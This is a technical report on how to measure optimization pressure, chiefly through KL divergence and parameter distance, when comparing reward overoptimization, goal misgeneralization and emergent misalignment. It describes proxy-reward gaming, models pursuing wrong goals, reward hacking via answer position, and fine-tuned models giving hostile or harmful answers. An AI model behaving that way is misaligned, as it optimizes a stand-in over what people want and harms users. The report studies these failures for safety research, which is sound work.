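# Measuring optimization pressure when comparing goal misgeneralization with reward overoptimization

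## Two kinds of failure and the claim of low pressure

Optimization pressure is how strongly a procedure has pushed a system towards scoring well on its training objective. In AI safety, the term usually comes up in discussions of overoptimization, the problem that the objective only approximates what people want, so pushing hard towards it can lead a system away from what they want. The obvious remedy is to push less. Developers can stop training early, penalise a system for drifting from where it started, or pick the best of ten candidate answers instead of the best of ten thousand. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind traces one family of such methods to the intuition that an agent needs more "optimization pressure" to find a way of gaming its reward than to find the behaviour its designers wanted. DeepMind doubts that the benefit justifies the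 loss in performance, since the restraint weakens good planning along with bad. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) is more favourable to limiting optimization, and argues for a principled limit on how far anyone optimizes a general-purpose system.

In goal misgeneralization, a second kind of failure, the system learns the wrong goal even though the objective is correct. Some cases seem to involve very little optimization pressure. If so, a limit on pressure tight enough to prevent overoptimization may do nothing to prevent goal misgeneralization, because the system learns the wrong goal before it reaches the limit. Whether these cases do involve little pressure depends on how one measures it.

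### Overoptimization

A policy is the rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action or response. The proxy reward is the score that a procedure optimizes as a stand-in for what people want. In an experiment, researchers can also keep a gold reward, a score they treat as the truth and use to judge the result but not to train the policy. Overoptimization happens when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls.

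The same thing can happen at a driving school that pays its instructors by pass rate. At first, higher pass rates mean better drivers. Once the easy gains run out, the instructors start drilling pupils on the examiners' usual routes, and they spend hours on one awkward roundabout that they used to spend on motorway driving. Pass rates keep rising, but the pupils drive worse than last year's.

The idea is older than language models. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe the general case, in which people use a metric to improve a system to such an extent that further optimization is useless or harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made this effect measurable for language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model (a network that scores responses) in place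 of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of pairs of responses. They then optimized against a smaller model and measured how the large model's score, the gold reward, changed.

A gap between the two scores does not yet amount to overoptimization in this sense. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Anyone who picks responses with a high proxy reward is then picking partly for luck. For a response with proxy reward x̂, Gao and colleagues derive an expected gold reward of

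x̂ · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

With equal variances, a response that scores 2 on the proxy has an average gold reward of 1. The gold reward is lower than the proxy score at every level of pressure, but it keeps rising, so more optimization still helps. For the gold reward to fall, something else must happen, for instance the policy producing responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. This report therefore defines the onset of overoptimization, the amount of pressure at which the failure first appears, as the point where the gold reward peaks, not the point where the two scores diverge.

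### Goal misgeneralization

Suppose an owner trains a dog to come when called, always calling from beside the kitchen door and giving a treat each time the dog reaches them. The treats reward the right thing. One day the owner calls from the garden, and the dog trots to the kitchen door. It can hear and run perfectly well, but it has learned to go to the door when called.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning. They define it as an agent earning low reward in conditions that differ from training while still acting capably, as if it were optimizing a different reward. They separate this from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or does nothing sensible. To make the difference precise, they compare two probabilities of a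 trajectory τ (the sequence of states and actions). The first, p_agt(τ), assumes the system is an agent pursuing some reward function, and the second, p_dev(τ), assumes it is a "device" following a rule with no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when test reward is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

Goal misgeneralization differs from overoptimization in its training signal. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, stress that it can occur even when the designers specified the task correctly. It also doesn't require reinforcement learning. A companion post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, describes a language model that learned a task from a few examples in its prompt and then asked redundant questions.

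Langosco and colleagues use "proxy" for the wrong goal the agent learns, while Gao and colleagues use it for the score being optimized. Here it always has the second meaning. In a case of goal misgeneralization, the proxy reward is therefore the training reward, which was correct, and the dog's door is called the wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues give a reason to expect a wrong goal to take hold under little pressure. They expect wrong goals to be easier to learn than the intended one, because wrong goals rely on simpler features or bring reward more often. If so, training may well reach a wrong goal first. If that goal earns full reward in training, further training has nothing to correct.

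The same paper also gives grounds for doubt. One precondition it lists is a training environment diverse enough to teach robust capabilities. Without that, systems tend to memorise action sequences and then fail incompetently, which does not count as goal misgeneralization. Competence takes training, so a failure that requires competence also requires some optimization pressure. The paper's own analogy also involves more than light pressure. Evolution selected for genetic fitness over a long history and produced people who care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants.

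General improvement would not obviously fix the problem either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a model of how the world works and a separate model of reward. If the reward model is systematically biased, a better world model only makes the system plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

### Where emergent misalignment fits

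Much of the discussion of low pressure concerns emergent misalignment, a more recent finding in which a language model shows broad misaligned behaviour after exposure to a narrow set of bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models (trained them further) to write code with security holes, and then got hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups this with goal misgeneralization under the heading "Unintended Misgeneralization". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines goal misgeneralization broadly enough to include it, as a model drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data.

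On the stricter definition the fit is poor, mainly because of the data. Unlike the dog's treats, the coding examples were themselves wrong, since they answered a user's ordinary request for help with vulnerable code and no warning. A model that goes on to give bad medical advice has arguably extended what its trainers showed it, and it is hard to say what the correct lesson from those examples would have been. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a cleaner language-model case, in which all the training data are correct. The right answer to every training question is at option A, and the model learns to choose that position.

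The other difficulty is that a misaligned model of this sort may not have a goal at all. The *Peer Review File* for the paper by Betley and colleagues records an unresolved argument about this. One referee held that the model "just infers a latent objective during training" and carries it over to other questions, which would make this ordinary goal misgeneralization. Betley and colleagues strongly disagreed, replying that the bad behaviours were too varied to suggest an objective and that later work on the models' internals had found something more like a character trait, a "toxic persona". In an earlier round they had called the exact relationship between emergent misalignment and goal misgeneralization "very unclear". The published paper describes emergent misalignment as diffuse and non-goal-directed, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the reason narrow data generalise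 so broadly as contested.

So evidence about emergent misalignment is evidence about goal misgeneralization only under the looser definition. It matters for the practical question under either definition, since a limit that stops overoptimization might fail to prevent emergent misalignment too.

### Three kinds of measure

*Take Goodhart Seriously* gives an exact theoretical definition of pressure. It considers all possible settings of a network's parameters and keeps those whose proxy score is in the top fraction α. Pressure grows as α shrinks towards zero. Researchers can't measure α in a real training run, because they would have to score every possible setting. In practice they use quantities that they can count or estimate, and five of these are candidates for a common measure.

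| What it records | Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| What went in | Gradient steps | Count the updates to the network's weights |
| What went in | Number of examples | Count the items in the training set or the prompt |
| How far the system moved | KL divergence | Compare the probabilities that the final and starting policies give to responses, in nats (units of the natural logarithm) |
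| How far the system moved | Parameter distance | Compute the size of the change in the weights between two checkpoints |
| What the pushing achieved | Proxy reward gained | Subtract the starting policy's proxy reward from the final one |

Inputs are the easiest to report but the least direct measures of optimization pressure, since a thousand tiny steps may change nothing. Measures of movement show how much the model changed but not in which direction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls KL divergence "the optimization distance from the starting model", but a random change to the weights would also move a model some distance without optimizing anything. Proxy reward gained is the only one of the five measures that refers to the objective. Its drawback is that points in a video game and points from a reward model are different units.

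These kinds of measure can rank the same runs in opposite orders. In a hypothetical example, two teams train the same language model to write customer-service replies, using a proxy reward that predicts customer satisfaction. Team A trains briefly at a high learning rate, so each step changes the weights a lot. Its model picks up a new tone, which adds about 0.1 nats of KL divergence from the starting model per word, or 20 nats over a 200-word reply, but hardly affects the reward. Team B trains for a long time at a low learning rate, and its model learns only to open every reply with an apology, which the starting model did in one reply out of a hundred. If nothing else about the replies changes, the KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, but the apology raises the reward a lot.

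| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | 100 | 2,000 |
| Examples | 500 | 10,000 |
| KL divergence | 20 nats | 4.6 nats |
| Parameter distance (arbitrary units) | 8 | 2 |
| Proxy reward gained | 0.2 | 1.5 |

Team B applied more optimization pressure than Team A as measured by steps, examples and reward, but less as measured by KL divergence and parameter distance. The inputs (steps and examples) and reward agree here, but they don't have to. If a Team C found the same apology after 50 steps and 250 examples, it would have used fewer steps and examples than Team A and gained far more reward.

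### What a claim of low pressure must specify

Suppose someone says that Team B's model learned to grovel under low pressure. The claim is true if we measure pressure by KL divergence with a cut-off of 10 nats, but false if we count gradient steps with a cut-off of 1,000. It has no truth value until the speaker specifies a measure and a cut-off.

A measure of optimization pressure also needs a starting point. If we measure from random weights, no large language model has failed under low pressure, because all of them have been pretrained on a vast body of text. Studies of language models normally count from a later point. Gao and colleagues, for example, start from a pretrained model that has been further trained on human demonstrations. A game-playing agent typically starts from random weights, so its count includes learning to play, while the language model's count leaves out learning to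 write. A comparison that ignores this difference will tend to make the language model's failure look like it took less pressure.

The onset of overoptimization is a practical threshold for low pressure, since it is roughly where a developer would want to set a limit. Any round number would be arbitrary. The claim of low pressure then means that, on the same measure and from a comparable starting point, the wrong goal appears at less pressure than it takes for the gold reward to peak, which evidence could refute.

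### Five cases

Five published set-ups cover the two failures and the disputed one.

- In best-of-n overoptimization, Gao and colleagues draw n responses from a language model, keep the one with the highest proxy reward, and raise n, with no training of the policy.
- In reinforcement-learning overoptimization, they instead train the policy itself to score well on the proxy reward.
- The CoinRun agent of Langosco and colleagues learns a video game in which a coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level, and then plays levels where the coin lies elsewhere.
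- In narrow fine-tuning, Betley and colleagues train language models on bad examples from a single domain, such as insecure code, and question them about other things.
- In the case of in-context examples, which comes from work by Afonin and colleagues that *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites, the narrow bad examples stand in the model's prompt and the weights never change.

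## KL divergence from the starting policy

Researchers who study overoptimization usually plot their results against KL divergence, so this is the measure with the best published curves. It compares what two policies do and ignores how training got from one to the other. Write π₀ for the starting policy and π for the new one. For a prompt x,

KL(π || π₀) = the average of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the responses y that π produces.

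In practice, researchers estimate the KL divergence by sampling many responses from the new policy, dividing each response's probability under the new policy by its probability under the starting policy, and averaging the natural logarithms of those ratios. The divergence is zero if the two policies behave identically and positive otherwise.

Take a model that answers a single yes-or-no question. At the start it answers yes half the time, and after some training nine times out of ten. A yes is now 1.8 times as likely as before and a no only a fifth as likely, so the divergence is

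0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 ≈ 0.37 nats.

If training continues until the model always answers yes, the KL divergence rises to log 2, or 0.69 nats, and further training doesn't increase it. KL depends on how unlikely the final behaviour was under the starting policy, not on how much training it took to produce.

### Choices that change the number

KL divergence is not symmetric. In the example, swapping the two policies gives KL(π₀ || π), which is 0.51 nats when the model answers yes 90% of the time and infinite when it always does, because the starting policy sometimes gave an answer that the new one never gives. KL(π || π₀), which the literature often calls the reverse direction, is large when the new policy often does things that the starting policy rarely did. The forward direction, KL(π₀ || π), is large when the new policy has mostly stopped doing things that the starting policy often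 did. Neither value can be calculated from the other alone, so a figure in nats is hard to interpret unless the paper reporting it states the direction.

The divergence also depends on the length of the response. A language model writes a response token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), and the divergence of the whole response is the sum over its tokens. In the customer-service example, Team A's new tone added up to 20 nats over 200 words, and would add up to 100 nats over 1,000. Dividing by the number of tokens removes the effect of length, but it can make a single decisive change look small. Team B's apologies came to 4.6 nats over a whole reply, which is only about 0.02 nats per token if the reply is 200 tokens long.

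The KL divergence also depends on which prompts it is averaged over. Suppose fine-tuning moves a model by 10 nats on requests for code and not at all on anything else. If one in a hundred ordinary requests is about code, the average over ordinary traffic is 0.1 nats. The choice of prompts is especially awkward for emergent misalignment, because the failure consists of bad answers to questions unlike the training data, and KL on the training prompts leaves those answers out.

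When an agent acts over many steps, its actions affect which states it encounters next, so one must also choose whether to compare policies by the actions they take in each state or by how often they visit each state. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of diabetes patients, where a policy doses insulin and the proxy reward puts too much weight on insulin's cost. The optimized policy gives slightly less insulin than the starting policy at any given moment, so their actions look similar. But the shortfall accumulates, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

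They then trained policies with penalties on each kind of divergence. At its best setting, a KL penalty on actions left the true reward at about −73,400, no better than the starting policy's −72,600. A KL penalty on the states and actions visited raised it to −48,900. Averaging is part of the problem with the action-based figure, as it is with tokens, because a difference that is tiny at each step can be large in total over a long episode. Laidlaw and colleagues note that the two kinds of divergence coincide for a chatbot that gives one reply and stops. The two differ for game-playing agents, and for language models that work over many turns or use tools.

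### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling changes no weights, but it still produces a new policy, whose response to a prompt is the winner of n draws. The standard formula for its divergence from the starting policy is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Each possible response can be assigned a percentile u, between 0 and 1, by proxy reward, so that u is uniformly distributed for a single draw from the starting policy. For the best of n draws, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the log of the ratio between the two policies is log n + (n − 1) log u. The KL divergence is the average of this log ratio over best-of-n responses. Since log u averages −1/n for those responses, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

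| n | KL by the formula |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 nats |
| 100 | 3.6 nats |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats |

Best-of-n can't move a policy very far, because KL grows with the logarithm of n. Reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion samples per prompt.

The formula does not include the reward. Drawing 1,000 responses and keeping the last in alphabetical order would also move the policy by 5.9 nats, without making the responses any better.

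The derivation assumes that no response comes up twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the formula is an upper bound for every n and every prompt, though many papers had treated it as exact. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 1,000, that error is negligible if δ is far below one in a million, as it usually is for a long, open-ended reply.

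The formula is less accurate for short answers. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which has the higher reward. As in the yes-or-no example, the true divergence can never exceed 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps rising without limit as n grows. They also tested Google's Gemma 9B on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" and found that the formula was well off by the time n reached about 20.

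### The curves for overoptimization

The reference point for later work is the experiment by Gao and colleagues, which used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers held back a tenth of them for validation. The policy, usually a model with 1.2 billion parameters, answered a broad mix of written instructions. The researchers optimized it against each proxy with best-of-n sampling and, separately, with reinforcement learning, using the standard algorithm PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. They set the starting policy's average reward to zero, so every score is a gain over that policy.

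One of the test questions was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer that scored highest on the proxy was a sponge, which had a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 1,000, it was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a much higher proxy reward (0.90) and a far lower gold reward (−0.34). With n = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which had the highest gold reward of the three. Results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth pattern appears only in the average over many questions.

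Gao and colleagues describe that pattern with one curve for each method. They measure distance as d = √KL because KL grows roughly with the square of a small change in the policy. In both curves, α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization reduces it. Both values depend on the method and the reward model. Overoptimization begins at the peak of each curve, where the derivative is zero.

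| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward R(d) | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Derivative | α − 2βd | α − β − β log d |
| Peak | d = α/(2β) | log d = α/β − 1 |
| KL at the peak | α²/(4β²) | e^(2(α/β − 1)) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |

(A caption in the paper labels α/(2β) as the maximum gold score for best-of-n. It is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

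Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning is less reliable at short distances. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, and they say it probably doesn't hold there. This makes it less useful for studying low optimization pressure, since a wrong goal that appears early would have to show up at short distances.

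The onset for reinforcement learning is also very sensitive to the fit. If α/β rises from 3 to 4, the peak moves from about 55 nats to about 400. For best-of-n, the same change moves the peak from 2.25 nats to 4. These ratios are hypothetical, but the reinforcement learning peak depends exponentially on α/β because of the curve's form, so a small error in the fitted values can put the estimated onset far from the true one.

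KL works well as a measure of optimization pressure within a single method. Policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL, even though the larger one started from a higher score and had less to gain. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not measurably change the gold reward at a given KL. The penalty only stopped the run sooner, much like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

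KL is a poor measure for comparing optimization pressure across methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. Beirami's correction can only widen this gap, because the true KL for best-of-n is at or below the figure from the formula. If KL were the common scale, a policy trained by reinforcement learning would count as having undergone several times the pressure of an equally overoptimized best-of-n policy.

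Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between methods, for two reasons. First, some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the proxy or the gold reward. Picking the last answer in the alphabet is an extreme case, and Team A's new tone in the customer-service example is a more ordinary one. Second, a very small change in the right place can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL, as Team B's apologies did.

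There is therefore no single number of nats below which pressure is low. A wrong goal that appears at 10 nats could be well before the onset under reinforcement learning but well past it under best-of-n sampling. The onset also depends on how often the developers retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining it at k evenly spaced points adds β·d·log k to the gold reward, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances d add up. Differentiating again puts the peak at k times the old distance, or k² times the old KL. Retraining the reward model once more, so that k = 2, would let the policy travel four times as far in nats before the gold reward began to fall. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and they expect it to fail when k is large.

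### Training directly on preferences

Neither curve covers a model that learns from a fixed set of examples, which is how researchers usually produce emergent misalignment. The most similar methods with published curves are direct alignment algorithms, which skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly to favour the response that people preferred in each pair. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such algorithms and seven KL budgets. Instead of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

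Performance rose with KL and then fell, as it had for Gao and colleagues. Rafailov and colleagues saw the same pattern when they plotted an estimate of forward KL, so the basic finding does not depend on the direction of KL. With loose KL budgets, the models did best after about a quarter of the training data and then got worse, which suggests that overoptimization can also begin early in training.

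The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n curve, did about as well. The data therefore confirm that there is a peak but not which method's curve a directly trained model follows. The smallest model reached much higher KL than the others under the same settings and began to overoptimize almost at once, whereas Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made hardly any difference to where the peak fell.

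Overoptimization strictly requires a proxy reward that keeps rising. These algorithms have no separate proxy, only an implicit one equal to a constant times log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]. Averaged over the policy's own responses, this implicit reward equals the same constant times KL(π || π₀), which makes the comparison tidier but a little circular.

The paper also gives an example in which two policies achieve the same training loss but have very different KL divergences from the starting policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two contradictory judgements: one person preferred the first response to the second, and another preferred the second to the first. A policy that splits its answers evenly between those two minimises the loss, and so does a policy that always gives the third response, which neither judgement covers. If the starting policy gave the third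 response 2% of the time and divided the rest equally between the other two, the even split is 0.02 nats away from it and the policy that always gives the third response is 3.9 nats away.

### How much KL the data can support

The curves leave open where the peak ought to fall for a reward model trained on a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the attainable gain in gold reward grows in proportion to

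√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget.

Each term is a separate limit. Suppose that gold rewards under the starting policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then no policy within K nats of the start can gain more than σ√(2K) on average, however it came about. That is the limit from KL. The limit from data arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, and a policy has no information about the quality of any others. The best of 2M draws from a normal distribution lies at most about σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean, so the gain can't exceed that either. (The full result multiplies M by the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.)

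Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Because the growth is logarithmic, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the sensible budget (log M rises from 6.4 to 12.6) and increases the attainable gain by only 40%.

In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward, and they trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and plain log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to choose between them. With noisy labels, plain log M fitted that proxy slightly better. The square root had a clearer advantage for the two larger proxies.

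The tests mostly concern M, though. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and trained no policies, and their best-of-n runs stopped at n = 8,192, a KL divergence of 8 nats. Their law describes a ceiling that levels off, so it can't be used to predict how fast the gold reward falls once a policy is optimized too far. It also omits the size of the proxy, which shifted the peak in the earlier experiments.

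The limit from KL is still useful for judging claims of low pressure, because it applies to every method and to both the proxy and gold rewards. If rewards are roughly normal under the starting policy, a small KL rules out a large average gain in reward. (The limit doesn't hold for rewards with heavy tails, where extreme scores are less rare.) A large KL doesn't rule out a small gain, since the policy may have moved for reasons unrelated to reward, so a low reading deserves more trust than a high one. But the KL has to be quite small to rule out a large gain. Team B's 4.6 nats would permit a gain of three standard deviations, enough to take an average response to about the top one in a thousand.

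### KL and side effects

KL may be a better measure of how much training disturbs behaviour it wasn't aimed at than of optimization pressure. The evidence comes from work on forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. At the same performance on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less.

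To find out why, they designed a small experiment that they could repeat many times. They trained a network on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. The digit task was to tell odd from even, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Many policies could therefore solve the task perfectly, and some were much closer to the starting policy than others.

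Shenfeld and colleagues found that a quadratic curve in KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. They measured KL only on the new task, yet it predicted the loss of abilities outside that task. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% of the variation. They also worked out which set of correct labels would require the least KL, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than the correlation because they changed the KL deliberately and the forgetting changed with it.

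There are two reasons not to rely on the R² of 0.96. It was measured with forward KL, KL(π₀ || π), while the overoptimization curves use reverse KL, which gave 0.93 in the same experiment. More importantly, it comes from a three-layer network classifying small images. In their experiments with language models, Shenfeld and colleagues found an R² of 0.71, which they attribute to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. That may be right, but R² would also be lower if other things besides KL caused forgetting.

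Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, give some reason to doubt that KL is the whole explanation. They too found that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. But removing the KL penalty left the balance between learning and forgetting about the same, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They attribute the difference to the training data instead. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from responses it has just produced. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the model generated fresh examples at the start of each pass through the data.

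These findings are compatible. Shenfeld and colleagues also used no KL penalty, and they argue that a model stays close to its starting policy because it learns from its own responses. KL can therefore predict forgetting quite well even if a KL penalty isn't the best way to prevent it. The shape of the starting policy also seems to matter. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the objective corresponding to supervised fine-tuning caused slightly less forgetting than the one corresponding to reinforcement learning when the starting policy had one peak, but more when it had two. A curve relating KL to forgetting in one model may therefore not hold for another.

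For emergent misalignment, the comparison with supervised fine-tuning matters most because that is the usual way to produce it. Reinforcement learning produced a higher KL than best-of-n in one set of experiments and a lower KL than supervised fine-tuning in another, but the tasks were different and the two groups measured KL in opposite directions. Still, a narrowly fine-tuned model could easily have a high KL because of its training method, even without especially strong optimization towards its objective. A high KL would be a reason to expect side effects, but the forgetting experiments measured lost accuracy, and a model can become less accurate at classifying pictures of clothing without becoming hostile.

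## Distance moved in parameter space

Computing the distance between two checkpoints of a network doesn't require running it. Parameter distance therefore avoids most of the choices that complicate KL divergence, such as which prompts to use and how to account for response length. For example, in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured ten language models from checkpoints that other developers had already published. Parameter distance is harder to interpret than to compute, because the same distance can accompany a large change in behaviour, a small one or none.

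### Versions of the measure

Write δ for the list of changes to all the weights. Researchers summarise it in four common ways.

- The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The relative norm divides this by the norm of the original weights.
- The share of weights changed is the fraction of entries in δ that are not zero. Papers often report the unchanged share instead, under the name sparsity.
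- The rank applies to one weight matrix at a time and counts the independent directions in its change. A rank of 1 means that every row of the change is a multiple of the same row.

Take a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and change it in two ways that have the same norm.

| | Change the diagonal only | Change every entry equally |
|---|---|---|
| Change per entry | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| Euclidean norm | 1 | 1 |
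| Share of weights changed | 0.1% | 100% |
| Rank | 1,000 | 1 |

The diagonal change looks tiny by share and as large as possible by rank.

The Euclidean norm also grows with the size of the network. Changing every weight by 0.001 gives a norm of 1 in a network with a million weights and about 63 in one with 4 billion. The relative norm corrects for this if the two networks have weights of similar size. The relative norm makes less sense for an agent that starts from random weights, because it divides by the size of an arbitrary starting point.

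Low-rank adapters (LoRA) fix the maximum rank of the weight update in advance. The developer freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 8 has about 65,000 trainable numbers, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. But BA usually has no zeros, so the adapter can still change every effective weight. A low rank also doesn't imply a small gain in performance. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that adapters of rank 1 can match full training in reinforcement learning.

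### Identical networks far apart

A ReLU unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, an input of 2 produces an output of 2. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and the outgoing weight by 1/10 makes the unit compute 20 instead of 2, but the outgoing weight turns this back into 2. The output is unchanged for every input, so the KL divergence from the original network is exactly zero. The weights, however, have moved by √(9² + 0.9²), or about 9, more than six times the norm of the original weights.

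*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used this rescaling to criticise a different measure, the flatness of the loss around a trained network. Any positive factor works, so two networks that compute the same function can be arbitrarily far apart in parameter space. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the version for units with a bias and notes that every hidden unit can have its own factor.

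The loss is constant along this direction, so the gradient has no component there and does not push the parameters along it. But many other directions change behaviour only slightly, and the parameters can move far along those.

### Sensitive and insensitive directions

The Fisher information matrix F describes how strongly a policy's probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. Its eigenvectors are directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue says how sensitive the policy is in that direction. For a small change δ,

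KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

For changes this small, it makes no difference which of the two policies comes first in the KL divergence.

Suppose the eigenvalue is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A step of length 0.01 in the sensitive direction gives a KL of ½ × 100 × 0.01², or 0.005 nats. The same step in the insensitive direction gives 0.0000005 nats, which is 10,000 times smaller. The second step would have to be 100 times as long to reach the same KL. The eigenvalue is zero in the direction of the ReLU rescaling, so no step in that direction would reach it.

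Zhu and colleagues derive a limit from this approximation. If a small update changes the policy by at most K nats of KL, and the policy's sensitivity is at least μ in every direction the update can take, the update's length is at most about √(2K/μ). When K is 0.005 nats, this limit is 0.01 if μ is 100 and 1 if μ is 0.01. A low KL therefore guarantees a short distance only if the policy is sensitive enough in every direction the update can take.

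Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with each of two methods and found a gap between them almost as wide as the one in this example. One method, GRPO, is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The other, evolution strategies, uses no gradients. At each step it makes 30 copies of the model, adds random noise to the weights of each, and moves the model towards the noise that scored well. The first task was Countdown, a test of arithmetic reasoning.

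| | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (20.5% before training) | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| Euclidean norm of the weight change | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| KL on the task | 0.21 nats | 0.38 nats |
| Share of weights changed | 96% | 12% |

Evolution strategies moved the weights 87 times as far, for the same accuracy and a lower KL.

Nearly all of the distance the weights moved in Hoy and colleagues' experiment is noise. They show that evolution strategies takes a random walk in directions that don't affect the reward. After T steps, the squared distance from the starting weights is about α²dT/N, where α is the learning rate, d the number of weights and N the number of noisy copies. For their model of about 4 billion weights, with α = 0.00075, T = 100 and N = 30, the formula gives a distance of about 87, which is what they measured. A reward that scored the copies at random would have moved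 the weights about as far without optimizing for anything.

The extra distance may still have done some harm. After the model had learned four tasks in a row, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. But its score on a test of following instructions had risen by 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fallen by 1.3 with GRPO.

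### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

Mukherjee and colleagues compared language models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. They report that only 5% to 30% of the weights had changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 14% had changed after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94%. Judged by the share of weights changed, reinforcement learning therefore seems to alter a model only slightly. Its effect looks much larger when judged by rank, since the average rank of the updates was at least 99.2% of the maximum in the four models whose rank they report. The diagonal change above shows how an update can be both sparse and full rank.

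The 5% to 30% figure depends partly on the tolerance. PPO training changed 19% of one model's weights at the standard tolerance and 48% at a tolerance a thousand times stricter. Another model in the paper's appendix had 47% of its weights changed even at the standard tolerance.

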